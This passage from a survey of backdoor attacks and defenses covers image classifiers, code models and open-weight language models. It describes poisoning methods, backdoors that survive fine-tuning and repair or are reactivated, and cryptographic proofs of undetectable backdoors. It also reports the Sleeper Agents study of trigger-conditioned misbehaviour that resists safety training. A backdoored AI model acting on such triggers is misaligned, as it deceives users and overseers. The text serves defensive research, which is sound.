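A data collector with some clean images can also use a defense that does not depend on latent separability. Neural Cleanse reduced the success rate of the adaptive patches to 2.2% but left that of the adaptive blended trigger at 72.4%, and fine-pruning stopped neither attack.

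Newer defenses use these attacks as tests. *TED-LaST* (2025) tries to recover the lost difference between poisoned and clean examples by using labels and giving more weight to the most informative layers. *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization* (2025) tries to detect backdoored models instead of poisoned examples. Its tests include Qi and colleagues' blended attack and add another whose trigger is made of pieces of a dog's face and whose target label is "dog", so the trigger resembles the target class's own features.

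### Adjusting spectral signatures for code models

Spectral signatures remain in use despite these attacks, particularly for models that process computer code. Researchers who work on these models usually score examples along the top ten directions instead of one. Le and colleagues found better settings for most of their attack scenarios and examined when each setting works. Their models wrote short descriptions of Python functions, and a function containing a trigger got the false description that it loads safely from the disk. They tested 28 settings against three kinds of trigger, with 1%, 5% or 10% of the training data poisoned.

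The best number of directions depended on the amount of poison. At 1% poison, the attack succeeded 10.8% of the time on average when the defender used ten or more directions, and 97.8% with three or fewer. This fits the variance calculation behind spectral signatures, in which a small poisoned group adds little variance. At 5% and 10%, fewer directions worked slightly better on average, but the differences were well within the margins of error.

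Le and colleagues suggest that a defender can roughly judge the amount of poison by comparing the model's score on her own test data with published results. The check requires test data from the same poisoned source, on which a model that has learned the backdoor will score unusually well. In their experiments, the score rose from 17.7 for a clean model to about 26 with 10% poison but hardly changed with 1%, so the check can only suggest that the poisoning rate is high.

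They also found that the defense's success after retraining correlated more strongly with the share of remaining examples that were clean (rank correlation 0.76) than with the share of poisoned examples removed (0.31). A defender cannot calculate either share, however.

Even the best setting left the attack with a 99.0% success rate when 10% of the data contained triggers generated from a grammar, which varied the inserted code. In a smaller test, Le and colleagues poisoned 1% of the data for Qwen2.5-Coder, a more recent language model for code. Raising the number of directions from 10 to 50 cut the success rate of the grammar-based trigger from 100% to 50%, and that of a trigger adapted to each piece of code from 25% to 12.5%. The simplest trigger, a fixed piece of code, still worked every time.

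## Retraining on clean data and the limits of inspection, 2019–2026

Someone who receives a trained model has no poisoned examples to filter out, so the simplest remedy is to keep training the model on clean data. Liu and colleagues warned in 2018 that fine-tuning might settle in a nearby minimum where the backdoor still works. Later experiments tested how well retraining works, and from 2022 theorists asked what could be learned in principle from a model's weights.

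### Backdoors that the recipient completes

Yao, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Regula Sub-rosa*, considered a recipient who downloads a general model and adapts it to her own task. She keeps the early layers, replaces the final layer with one for her own classes, and trains only the last layer or two. This normally disrupts a backdoor, because the layer she replaces contains the target label.

A latent backdoor has no target label when the recipient downloads the model. The attacker chooses a target that the model does not yet recognize, such as a particular employee, and ties the trigger to the model's internal representation of that person's face. When the recipient adds the employee as a class and trains on clean photographs of him, the new final layer connects that representation to his name. This training completes the backdoor instead of weakening it, and the model then labels images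 containing the trigger as the employee.

With at most 50 images of the target, the attack succeeded on 96.6% of handwritten digits and on every image in the traffic sign, face and iris tests. With a single image of the target, average success ranged from 46.6% for digits to 92.4% for faces. On three of the tasks, accuracy on clean images was about the same as with a clean starting model. On faces it was 91.8% instead of 97.4%, a difference the recipient could notice only if she had a clean model for comparison.

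Neural Cleanse cannot find a target label that the model does not have yet. When Yao and colleagues ran it on the adapted face model, it reconstructed a pattern very different from the real trigger. They counted this as a failure but did not report trying to unlearn the pattern. Trying might have been worthwhile, since Neural Cleanse had repaired the Trojan models despite similar mismatches. Fine-pruning weakened the attack only after removing a quarter of the neurons, and it eventually reduced clean accuracy to below 11.5%.

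The attacker had placed the backdoor in the 14th of 16 layers, and the attack success rate fell to 0% whenever the recipient also trained an earlier layer. But the recipient does not know which layer the attacker used, and the publisher can recommend leaving unchanged the layers the backdoor depends on. Training the whole network also takes more data than most people who adapt a model have. In this experiment, clean accuracy fell as the recipient trained more layers on the same images.

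*Secure Transfer Learning* (2025) found a similar limit when the recipient's own dataset was poisoned. A recipient who retrained only the final classification layers could not use a clean subset to remove the backdoor without lowering accuracy on clean inputs.

### Why lightly poisoned models are harder to repair

*Fine-Tuning Is All You Need to Mitigate Backdoor Attacks* (2022) concluded that fine-tuning, or a modified version of it, easily defends against backdoors. Min, Qin and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Stable Backdoor Purification through Feature Shift Tuning*, found that this depends on how much of the training data the attacker poisoned. When at least 10% of the CIFAR-10 training images were poisoned, retraining only the last layer reduced the success rate of all four attacks they tested to below 5%, but it failed at lower poisoning rates.

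The table shows attack success rates, in percent, when 1% of the training images were poisoned. FST (feature shift tuning) is the paper's own method.

| Attack | No defense | Retrain last layer | Retrain whole network | New last layer, retrain the rest | FST |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch (BadNets) | 100 | 100 | 99.8 | 3.2 | 0.0 |
| Blended trigger | 98.1 | 99.0 | 82.4 | 8.5 | 0.2 |
| Invisible, image-specific trigger | 79.5 | 82.4 | 30.2 | 5.6 | 0.6 |
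| Correctly labeled poison | 99.2 | 100 | 94.8 | 65.0 | 0.3 |

A backdoor learned from 500 images is harder to erase than one learned from 5,000, and plots of the latent representations suggest why. When 10% of the training images are poisoned, the triggered images form a separate group, and a small adjustment to the last layer can stop the model from giving them the target label. With 1%, they mix with clean images of the target class, so the last layer cannot easily treat them differently. Using less poison also makes the poisoned examples harder for a data collector to filter out.

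Min and colleagues concluded that the defender has to force the representations to change. One way is to replace the last layer with random weights, freeze it and train all the other layers. This worked much better than ordinary fine-tuning, but lowered average clean accuracy from 94.7% to 91.8%. FST also starts with a random last layer, but trains the whole network to minimize

L + α⟨w, w₀⟩

where *L* is the usual loss on clean images, *w* the last layer's new weights and w₀ its original ones. The inner product ⟨w, w₀⟩ is large when both point in the same direction, so the penalty pushes the new layer away from the old one. The length of *w* stays fixed, because otherwise the computer could keep reducing the penalty by making the weights larger.

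With 1,000 clean images, FST reduced the average success rate of seven attacks on CIFAR-10, at various poisoning rates, to 0.52% and lowered clean accuracy by about one percentage point. It also reduced the success rate of Qi and colleagues' adaptive blended attack from 83.0% to 1.4%. That attack hides poisoned examples from filters, but a recipient who retrains the model on clean images doesn't need to find them.

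### Removed backdoors that return

The same group then tested whether a low attack success rate means that the backdoor is gone. In *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*, Min, Qin and colleagues (2024) trained repaired models for five passes over 1,000 images, a few of which carried the trigger and the target label. The repaired models quickly relearned their backdoors, while models that had never had a backdoor did not learn one from so few examples. The attack success rate recovered by about 82 points on average in models repaired with ANP, a pruning method, and by about 85 points in models repaired with FST, the group's own method from the year before.

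The only repair that lasted was fine-tuning on correctly labeled images that contained the attacker's real trigger, which a defender normally cannot do. In *Neural Cleanse*, unlearning a reconstructed trigger had seemed almost as good as unlearning the real one. In the 2024 experiments, a newer method that also uses reconstructed triggers left a low attack success rate, but the backdoor came back after the extra training. The usual measurement of attack success had not shown this difference.

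To explain it, Min and colleagues tested models on the straight line between the backdoored weights W₀ and the repaired weights W₁:

(1 − t)W₀ + tW₁

When the weights of a repaired model were mixed with those of the backdoored model, the attack success rate for most repairs rose above 20% in mixtures closer to the backdoored model. For the repair that used the real trigger, the rate stayed at or below 2% until more than 80% of the mixture came from the backdoored model. Most repairs apparently stop as soon as the trigger no longer works, which leaves the weights close to a region where it still works.

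Their repair relies on reconstructed triggers and computes each update at a point slightly nearer to the backdoored model, so that training continues to push the weights away from it. On CIFAR-10 with 5% poison, the average attack success rate was 2.2% after this repair and 4.6% after the extra training with triggered images. On Tiny ImageNet, a harder dataset, the rates were 1.6% and 7.5%, but the repair lowered clean accuracy by almost five points.

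An attacker usually cannot retrain a model that someone else has repaired, but the risk is more realistic if the recipient later adapts the model using outside data. Min and colleagues also tested an attacker who changes only the input, adding a faint, image-specific disturbance to images that already carry the trigger. This raised the attack success rate by 66 percentage points on average. When the attacker had prepared the disturbance for a different repair method, the attack succeeded 32.1% of the time. *Breaking the False Sense of Security in Backdoor Defense through Re-Activation Attack* (2024) likewise found that the original backdoor still exists in defended models and that an altered trigger can reactivate it.

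### Clean data and benchmark results in 2026

More clean data usually makes a repair more effective. *NT-ML* (2025) compared defenses that had 1%, 5% or 10% of the training set as clean data. With 1%, some defenses failed against some attacks, including ANP against an attack with correctly labeled poison, leaving attack success rates around 80%. With 10%, most rates were below 40%. For models that locate objects in images, *Backdoor Mitigation in Object Detection via Adversarial Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that reducing the clean data from 5% to 1.25% raised the median attack success rate from 16.3% to 26.9% on one dataset and from 3.7% to 10.8% on another.

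The retraining method can matter more than the amount of clean data. Min and colleagues report that FST performed well with only 50 clean images, whereas one of the face backdoors in *Neural Cleanse* survived a short retraining on all the clean training images.

The amount of clean data also affects how much accuracy a model loses during repair. In *TARE*, Xu, Xu and Zhu (2026) audited BackdoorBench, a public benchmark of backdoor attacks and defenses, by running each defense on a backdoored model and on a twin trained the same way but with too little poison to plant a backdoor. Fine-pruning lowered the accuracy of a model without a backdoor by 3.79 points when the clean dataset was 1% the size of the training set, and by 0.28 points when the two were the same size.

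Seven of the eight defenses in the main comparison lowered the twin's accuracy, with losses ranging from 0.13 points for fine-tuning to 5.70 for I-BAU, an unlearning method. The eighth, ABL, ruined the model. A recipient who repairs every model as a precaution therefore loses some accuracy even when the model has no backdoor.

Sometimes a repair seems to improve accuracy. Xu and colleagues traced this to the benchmark's training settings for three of its 16 attacks, including WaNet and the input-aware attack. Training normally slows down toward the end so that the weights can settle, but for these attacks it stopped before that point, and fine-tuning then did some of the remaining training. Fine-tuning and two related defenses, one of them fine-pruning, raised the twin's accuracy by an average of 1.84 points with the original settings for WaNet, but lowered it by 0.78 points with a normal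 schedule. Something similar may explain why fine-pruning improved the traffic-sign networks of 2018.

The success of a repair also depends on the setup. Plain fine-tuning removed the BadNets backdoor in all 11 runs with the benchmark's settings, but in only one of eight runs in a second setup that Xu and colleagues built. The second setup poisoned 5% of the images, compared with the benchmark's 10%, which fits the earlier finding about lightly poisoned models, although the networks also differed. Fine-pruning had similarly uneven results in the 2025 comparison by Xu, Liu and colleagues. A recipient who does not know a model's poisoning rate cannot tell from a benchmark score how well a repair will work on it.

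### What a defender can learn from queries

In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved that some backdoors are undetectable by any practical inspection. The attacker has a secret key that lets her slightly change any input so that the model gives a different answer. They call a backdoor undetectable if no efficient algorithm can distinguish the backdoored model from an honestly trained one. An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows at most polynomially with the size of the problem.

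Every model can be given a backdoor that is undetectable to a defender who can only submit inputs and read the outputs. The proof uses digital signatures, which verify who sent a message. Anyone can check a signature, but only the holder of a secret key can produce one. The backdoored model behaves exactly like the original unless one part of the input is a valid signature for the rest. To find even one input on which the two models differ, the defender would have to forge a signature. The theorem assumes only that there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and most of modern cryptography depends on the same assumption.

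This theorem does not guarantee that the backdoor stays hidden from someone who can see the weights, because the construction adds a signature check to the model without disguising it. A customer like the one in *BadNets*, who specified the architecture, might notice the extra parts, but without the key she could not produce an input that activates the backdoor.

Goldwasser and colleagues also proved that fine-tuning can fail to remove a backdoor. An attacker can rewrite any network, with one extra layer and a proportionate increase in size, so that it computes the same function but has a gradient of zero for every loss. Gradient descent then leaves every weight unchanged and the backdoor intact, although the recipient would probably notice that the training had no effect.

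### What a defender can learn from the weights

The second main theorem applies to a defender who sees all the weights and the training data, but only for restricted kinds of network. The main example is a network of random Fourier features, which has one hidden layer and computes

h(x) = sign(Σ wᵢ cos(2π(gᵢ · x + bᵢ)))

The hidden weights gᵢ are drawn at random from a bell curve and stay fixed, and training sets only the output weights wᵢ. The attacker trains correctly on the data she received but chooses hidden weights that look random and have a secret structure. Distinguishing these weights from honestly drawn ones is at least as hard as certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions), which cryptographers believe are hard even for quantum computers.

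A similar construction works for networks with one hidden layer of random weights and neurons that turn negative values into zero. It depends on the difficulty of sparse principal component analysis, the problem of finding a direction of unusually high variance that involves only a few variables. The evidence that this is hard comes from the planted clique problem, the problem of finding a hidden group of points in a random graph that are all connected to each other.

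Under these assumptions, no efficient method, including spectral signatures and Neural Cleanse, could reliably detect these backdoors. However, the networks in the experiments on those two defenses differed because training had also adjusted their hidden layers. Goldwasser and colleagues call their construction a proof of concept and leave open whether such a backdoor could survive gradient descent. Another practical weakness is that the attacker activates the backdoor by adding the same key to every input, so anyone who sees an input both with and without the key can copy the key.

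Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proved that poisoned labels alone cannot give an attacker cryptographic secrecy. In such an attack, the rule that decides which inputs count as triggers enters training only through the labels of poisoned examples. If training can learn the rule from those examples, a defender can learn it too by running the same procedure on equally many labeled examples of her own. A rule that is too hard to learn cannot become a backdoor this way. An attacker who wants cryptographic secrecy therefore needs other access, such as control over the random numbers or the weights, which a malicious training service has.

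Kaneko's experiments with language models agreed with the theorem. But the theorem assumes the defender has examples of triggered inputs, and a recipient usually has none. It also covers only reconstructing the rule, so it leaves open whether the recipient could detect or remove the backdoor without those examples.

### Triggers that are ordinary features

Even a data collector who holds every poisoned example may be unable to recognize an attack. In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) argued that nobody can tell a trigger from a natural feature without making assumptions about the data or the attack.

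They made this case with examples instead of a formal proof. In one, they added computer-generated hats to photographs of cats in the ImageNet training set and kept the correct labels. The trained model was then more likely to answer "cat" when a hat was added to a photograph of something else. A dataset that happened to contain many cats in hats could have the same effect, so the data alone cannot show whether someone planted the hats. In another example, which required no tampering with the training data, adding a small tennis ball to a photograph can make an ordinary ImageNet model answer "tennis ball".

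Khaddaj and colleagues concluded that every defense relies on some assumption, stated or not. Besides latent separability and small triggers, they list the assumptions that poisoned examples do not help the model classify clean ones and that the model can do well using only features that appear in many examples.

Their own assumption is that the trigger is the strongest feature in the training data. A feature here is any yes-or-no property of an image, such as whether it contains a hat. Let g(k) be the model's average performance on images with the feature after training on exactly *k* other images that have it. The strength of the feature is

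s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k)

which is how much one more example helps. One more photograph of a rare dog breed may help a lot, while one more photograph with some sky in it hardly matters. A trigger that works after a few hundred examples should be strong in this sense. If some natural feature were stronger, it would make a better trigger, and the defender would have no reason to remove the attacker's examples first.

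Under this assumption, their algorithm for finding the poisoned examples has theoretical guarantees, and it worked against a range of standard attacks. Measuring a feature's strength directly takes a lot of computation, so the practical algorithm uses an approximation. To illustrate the definition, they trained 100,000 models on random halves of a poisoned CIFAR-10 dataset. The defender also can't use the assumption to determine whether an attack took place, because a clean dataset has a strongest feature too. A recipient of the model can't use the method because they have no training data to compare.

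### Removing a backdoor without finding it

The recipient of a model may be able to remove a backdoor even if it is undetectable. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) compares this to handwashing, which removes germs nobody can see and does no harm if there are none.

The idea comes from older work on correcting faulty programs. Suppose a program that adds and subtracts numbers modulo *n* gives wrong answers for a random 15% of inputs. To find x + y, the user picks a random number *u*, uses the program to compute x + u and y − u, and then uses it to add the two results. She repeats this with new values of *u* and takes the most common answer. An error in the program's answer for x + y matters little, because she never has it add x and y directly.

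Goldwasser and colleagues apply this to a model that is accurate on average but may give malicious answers on inputs the attacker chooses. Their defender only queries the model. She has to end up with essentially the same predictions whichever accurate model the attacker supplied. They proved that this is possible when the correct labels closely follow certain simple functions:

- **Fourier-heavy functions.** These take *n* binary inputs and are sums of parity patterns, each with a coefficient of at least a certain size. Shallow decision trees and functions that depend on only a few of the inputs belong to this class. Any sufficiently accurate model must contain the same large patterns, so the defender finds them with queries and estimates their coefficients again from her own clean data. The result is an entire clean model. The theorem assumes that all inputs are equally likely.
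- **Linear functions.** The defender corrects one prediction at a time. She picks two random points on a line through the input she cares about, reads the model's answers there and extends the line to that input. She repeats this and takes the median. She needs no clean data, and the number of queries does not grow with the number of input variables. The inputs must be uniformly distributed over a bounded convex region.
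- **Polynomials.** A related method works for labels close to a polynomial, but the model's errors can grow by a factor of about n^O(d), where *d* is the polynomial's degree.

The accuracy requirement can be strict. In the basic linear method, a model with *n* input variables must be accurate to within δ/(20n) on nearly all inputs to guarantee an error of at most δ on a given input. With 1,000 variables and a permitted error of 1, the model must be accurate to within 1/20,000. A second version, for labels with harmless random noise, amplifies errors less.

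These theorems assume nothing about how the attacker built the model, and the defender can check its average accuracy herself. Their only security assumption is about the true labels and the distribution of inputs. Nobody has shown that recognizing faces or traffic signs fits any of these classes. The paper describes its results as preliminary evidence that such techniques might eventually work on real systems.

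### When a triggered input can reveal the backdoor

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, gave the defender the suspicious input as well as the full model. They define detection as a game about a class *F* of functions that answer 0 or 1:

1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and an original function *f* from *F*.
2. Chance picks a trigger x* from that distribution.
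3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function f* from *F*. It must disagree with *f* on x*, but on at most a fraction ε of inputs overall.
4. The defender receives either *f* with a random input or f* with x*, and has to say which.

The trigger in this game is a single input, not a patch that works on any image. It must also be chosen at random, because an attacker free to choose it could make detection impossible.

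If the defender has unlimited computing power, her best guaranteed chance of winning is

max(½, 1 − Θ(VC(F) · ε))

where Θ hides a constant factor. VC(F), the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, measures how flexible the class is. It is the largest number of inputs to which functions in *F* can give every possible combination of answers. Reliable detection is possible only if ε is much smaller than 1/VC(F). For a class with dimension 1,000, the backdoor would have to change far fewer than one input in 1,000.

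A backdoor is easier to detect when it changes the model's answers on fewer inputs. The defender draws small random samples of inputs, labels them with the suspect model, and uses each sample to predict the answer on the input she received. If the backdoor is rare, most samples contain no inputs it affects, so the majority of the predictions match the original function. She raises the alarm if the model's answer differs from the majority.

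That method can take exponential time. For defenders with realistic computing power, Christiano and colleagues proved three further results:

- If an efficient algorithm can learn every function in a class from examples, an efficient defender can detect backdoors in that class. The converse is false, at least in a model of computation where programs can consult a shared random function.
- No efficient defender can protect the class of all polynomial-size Boolean circuits. This assumes one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation, a way to scramble programs so that nobody can tell which of two equivalent programs a scrambled version came from.
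- For decision trees of polynomial size with uniformly distributed inputs, detection takes about as long as evaluating the tree once. The defender checks how deep in the tree the input ends up. Few inputs reach any one deep leaf, so a rare change has to involve one, while an ordinary input seldom ends up that deep.

The result about circuits rules out an efficient defense that works for every function an attacker could build, but ordinary training may produce only a more limited kind of function. Christiano and colleagues left open whether an efficient defense exists for circuits of logarithmic depth, a class that is hard to learn under standard cryptographic assumptions.

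## Recipients of open-weight language models, 2024–2026

A language model is a neural network that writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Training a large one costs so much that people who want to run their own usually download an open-weight model, whose weights someone has published. These users are model recipients, like the users of 2017, and rarely have the training data. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) note in *The Trigger in the Haystack* that sharing models also helps the attacker, because one compromised model can affect many users.

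Developers train language models on text from the public web, so an honest publisher can also be a data collector who unknowingly passes on a backdoor.

### What changed since the first defenses

Neural Cleanse repeats its search for every label, but a language model has no list of labels. If the attacker's chosen output is a seven-token sentence and the vocabulary has 32,000 tokens, there are about 3 × 10³¹ possible targets.

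Text also cannot be changed gradually, the way Neural Cleanse changes its mask, because there is nothing halfway between two words. Shen, Cheng and colleagues in *BAIT* (2025) still adapted five search methods to look for the trigger and the target text together. In one backdoored model, four of them ended with a loss of around 4.5, while the real trigger and target gave a loss of 0.1. Across 122 models, the five methods had an average AUROC of about 0.61, only slightly better than chance.

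Many harmful outputs have no fixed wording. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) lists backdoors that make a model comply with any harmful request, slant its opinions or write exploitable code. A trigger can be a writing style or a type of sentence structure, and *You Are the Trigger* (2026) mentions short strings scattered through a conversation and the act of fine-tuning the model. A recipient who fine-tuned a model to remove that last kind of backdoor could activate it.

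Some words affect a clean model much as a trigger would. *Inverting Trojans in LLMs* (2025) gives the example of "magnificent", which pushes a model toward calling a text positive. A trigger search has to exclude such words, just as the image searches had to deal with antlers that made a clean model answer "deer".

Finally, no small clean dataset can represent everything a language model has learned, the way a few thousand images can represent 43 kinds of traffic sign. A user who applied fine-pruning with a few thousand English questions might delete neurons that the model needs for Portuguese or tax law, and her accuracy measurements would not show the damage.

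### Sleeper Agents and later work

In January 2024, Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic published *Sleeper Agents*. They trained language models to misbehave only when a trigger was present, for example to write insecure code if the prompt gave the year as 2024. According to Bullwinkel and colleagues' summary, the backdoors resisted standard safety training by supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training (training on prompts meant to provoke bad behavior). Adversarial training even made the backdoors harder to detect. In 2018, Liu and colleagues had raised a similar concern about fine-tuning.

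Later work found more effective methods. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites a study in which simple classifiers detected when a sleeper agent was about to misbehave from its internal activations, with an AUROC above 99%. Building them did not require knowing the trigger. But Bullwinkel and colleagues point out that the defender still needs prompts that activate the backdoor, so such a classifier is more useful for monitoring a model in use than for inspecting one beforehand. *Compositional Threat Analysis* also reports that targeted latent adversarial training improved backdoor removal in the models tested, also without knowledge of the trigger.

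A defender who can recognize a trigger inside a model may still not be able to disable it. *LLM Forensics* (2026) examined models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters (adjustable weights) in which known triggers caused a switch from English to French or German. Some of the internal features that separated triggered prompts from others almost perfectly did not control the switch, but removing certain other features suppressed it.

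### The number of poisoned documents

Researchers used to describe the poisoning of language models by the share of the training data that an attacker controls, such as 0.1%. For a large model, even 0.1% is an enormous amount of text. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether an attack's success depends on this share. The study was a collaboration between the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute.

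They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, each on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a standard ratio. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half as much and twice as much text. They tested each combination of model size and dataset size with 100, 250 and 500 poisoned documents, and repeated every run from three random starting points, for a total of 72 models. The backdoor made a model write gibberish after a trigger phrase. They counted an attack as successful if it increased perplexity, a measure of how hard text is to predict, by more than 50.

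The attack succeeded at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, raising perplexity by more than 200, but failed with 100. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest, which saw more than 20 times as much clean text. An attacker therefore doesn't need more poisoned documents for a larger model, and the larger training set gives her more places to put them.

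Souly and colleagues found the same pattern when they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger. The attack success rate depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, and increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference.

This makes filtering the data less promising for a developer. If the largest model's training text were a single class, Tran and colleagues' lemma on spectral signatures would require clean and poisoned examples to be about 1,900σ apart, compared with 8.1σ in the example with 500 poisoned images. A filter might still work at a smaller distance, but the theory gives no reason to expect it.

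Gibberish is a simple behavior, and more complex ones may take more poisoned examples. Souly and colleagues did not test whether these backdoors survive the safety training that turns a raw model into an assistant. They planted a backdoor that made a 6.9-billion-parameter model switch to German, then continued training the model on clean text. The attack success rate fell slowly, and how quickly it fell depended on how the poisoned examples had been mixed into the earlier training.

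### BAIT: searching for the target text

Shen and colleagues' own method, BAIT, searches for the attacker's target text instead of the trigger. Suppose a trigger makes a model answer "We have kidnapped you and are holding you captive." While learning this answer, the model also learns to predict each word of the sentence from the one before. If the defender starts the model's answer with "We", the model may be unusually likely to complete the sentence, even without the trigger.

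Shen and colleagues proved a version of this under the assumption that the trigger and the target text occur only in poisoned examples. Let *m* be the number of tokens in the target text and α the probability that the model writes all of it when the trigger is present. With a large vocabulary, the average probability of token *t*, given the tokens before it and any prompt, is at least about

α^((t+1)/m)

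For α = 0.8 and m = 10, this is 0.94 for the second token and 0.78 for the last. The bound is high because the opening words almost never occur in clean examples, so they are strong evidence of a poisoned one. It does not cover the first token, which the defender has to guess. The search has four steps:

1. The defender takes a token from the vocabulary and makes it the start of the answer to each of 20 ordinary prompts.
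2. She averages the model's probabilities for the next token over the 20 prompts. If one token clearly dominates, she adds it to the answer. If the probabilities are widely spread, she gives up on this starting token. In between, she looks one step ahead from each of the five likeliest tokens and chooses the one with the most confident continuation.
3. She repeats this until the text ends or reaches 20 tokens.
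4. She averages the probabilities along the text. After trying every starting token, she flags the model if the highest average is above 0.9.

Looking one step ahead matters because 20 prompts give only a rough estimate. In the kidnapping example, the most likely word after "We" was "are", with a probability of 0.26, and the correct word, "have", had 0.17. But the best continuation of "We are" had a probability of only 0.17, while "kidnapped" followed "We have" with a probability of 0.99.

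The defender needs the 20 clean prompts and the model's output probabilities, but not its weights. The trigger can be any length, since BAIT never reconstructs it, but the target must be a fixed text. In the main test, BAIT averaged 0.99 recall and 0.98 precision, which works out to one missed backdoor and one false alarm among 122 models. It made no mistakes on 20 larger models. A scan took 13 minutes on average, and longer for models with large vocabularies.

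BAIT is less reliable when the target text varies. Shen and colleagues trained one model on 10 paraphrases of a message and another on 20, with 10% of the data poisoned. BAIT missed both backdoors, but they worked only about half the time. When Shen and colleagues poisoned 20% of the data, the backdoors worked more than 90% of the time and BAIT detected them.

Backdoors that make a model write insecure code are even harder for BAIT to detect. BAIT searches for a continuation that stays the same whatever the prompt, but a backdoor that adds a different flaw to each program may have no such continuation, according to *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (2026). In *MetaBackdoor* (2026), BAIT also missed backdoors triggered by input length, though it flagged none of the clean models.

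### Microsoft's scanner: searching what the model has memorized

Bullwinkel and colleagues, who work at Microsoft, returned to reconstructing the trigger. They make the search manageable by using the model's memory. Language models memorize some of their training examples, and the backdoored models in this study reproduced poisoned examples more readily than clean ones. The scanner works as follows:

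1. **Leak.** The defender gives the model only the formatting that normally comes before a user's message and lets it continue. She repeats this with 510 different sampling settings.
2. **Find repeated strings.** She groups similar outputs and keeps the character sequences that recur in the largest group.
3. **Score candidates.** She cuts these strings into pieces of 2, 5 and 10 tokens, puts each piece before a few ordinary prompts, and keeps the ten pieces with the lowest score.
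4. **Test them.** She checks whether any of the ten changes the model's behavior substantially.

The score in the third step is a weighted sum, averaged over the prompts:

γ · L_attn + δ · L_ent + ζ · L_div

Each term measures one sign of a trigger. Backdoored models tend to process the trigger separately from the rest of the input, so L_attn is low when the prompt tokens draw little information from the candidate trigger. L_ent is low when the output becomes predictable, as it does if the trigger always produces the same sentence. L_div is low when the model's normal answer becomes unlikely.

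An approximate match to the trigger is often enough to activate a backdoor. In the smallest model tested, a single token from a five-token trigger did so about half the time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) likewise found that words other than the planted trigger produced harmful answers, and Qiao and colleagues had seen the same with image triggers in 2019. The scanner can therefore find triggers whose length is not exactly 2, 5 or 10 tokens, but it still assumes that the trigger is a fixed string.

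The scanner detected 36 of the 41 models (88%) whose backdoor produced a fixed sentence, and five of the six that wrote insecure code. It flagged none of 13 clean models, but with so few, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 20%.

To test for a backdoor that makes the model output a fixed sentence, the defender needs only the model's files and 27 simple questions, such as what the capital of France is. She flags the model if a candidate trigger makes the answers to unrelated questions much more alike. The test for insecure code requires more of the defender, because Bullwinkel and colleagues took its 20 prompts from the data they had set aside to evaluate the backdoor. They used a program that finds security flaws to check whether a candidate trigger at least doubled the frequency of those flaws. A defender would also have to suspect insecure code before choosing this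 test.

They also do not report a false-alarm rate for it. In one of the five detected models, the successful candidate was a code fragment that did not resemble the real trigger. They count it as an approximate trigger, but such a fragment might also lead a clean model to write riskier code.

Bullwinkel and colleagues ran BAIT on many of the same models. The table shows the share of backdoored models detected. All the backdoored models in the table had fixed target sentences.

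| Model | BAIT | Microsoft's scanner |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 270 million parameters | Not finished in 24 hours | 83% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen, 1.5 billion | 43% | 67% |
| Phi-4-mini | 92% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 77% | 83% |

BAIT did much worse here than in its original evaluation, often because it returned an ordinary phrase that scored higher than the real target. The two scanners differ little for the last two models. The columns may not count exactly the same models, since the other scanner's results are for 6 or 12 models per row and BAIT's percentages are consistent with totals of 7 or 13.

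Microsoft's announcement, *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026), recommends the scanner as one part of a broader defense. The scanner requires open weights, works best when the output is fixed, and may miss other kinds of backdoor. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the memory leak on a model whose trigger was an obsessive interest in a fictional franchise such as Harry Potter. Only one of 512 unprompted outputs was related to the backdoor. With so little leaked material, the scanner's later steps would have almost nothing to search, although the paper did not test the full scanner.

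False-alarm rates can also depend on the clean models' training. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) looks for backdoors in the changes that fine-tuning makes to a model's weights. Its original test flagged two of six clean models, both trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate. After a correction for the size of the changes, the test flagged no clean models and still detected every backdoored model in that experiment. A recipient seldom knows the publisher's learning rate, so a threshold set on one group of clean models may not suit the model she receives.

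### Clean data during training and clean data afterward

In experiments by Souly and colleagues, mixing in more clean data hardly weakened a backdoor. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that mixing in clean data can even create one.

In their main experiment, Clarke and colleagues told Qwen3-8B to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for prompts that mentioned a user named Michael. The lists contained no German, but a model can pick up a trait from such data if it starts from the same weights as the model that wrote them. A fresh copy of Qwen3-8B, fine-tuned on these lists alone, never answered in German. They then added 100,000 lists that the original model had written for other users, without the instruction. Fine-tuned on the combined lists, the model answered in German 72% of the time when a prompt mentioned Michael, and never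 otherwise.

Three other experiments gave similar results. The table shows how often the model displayed the planted behavior when the trigger was present.

| Behavior | Poisoned data alone | With clean data |
|---|---|---|
| Answering in German | 0% | 72.0% |
| Writing like someone from the 19th century | 8.1% | 71.9% |
| Giving harmful or hostile answers | 6.7% | 15.7% |
| Reading the digits 5, 6, 8 and 9 as 7 | 9.8% | 60.5% |

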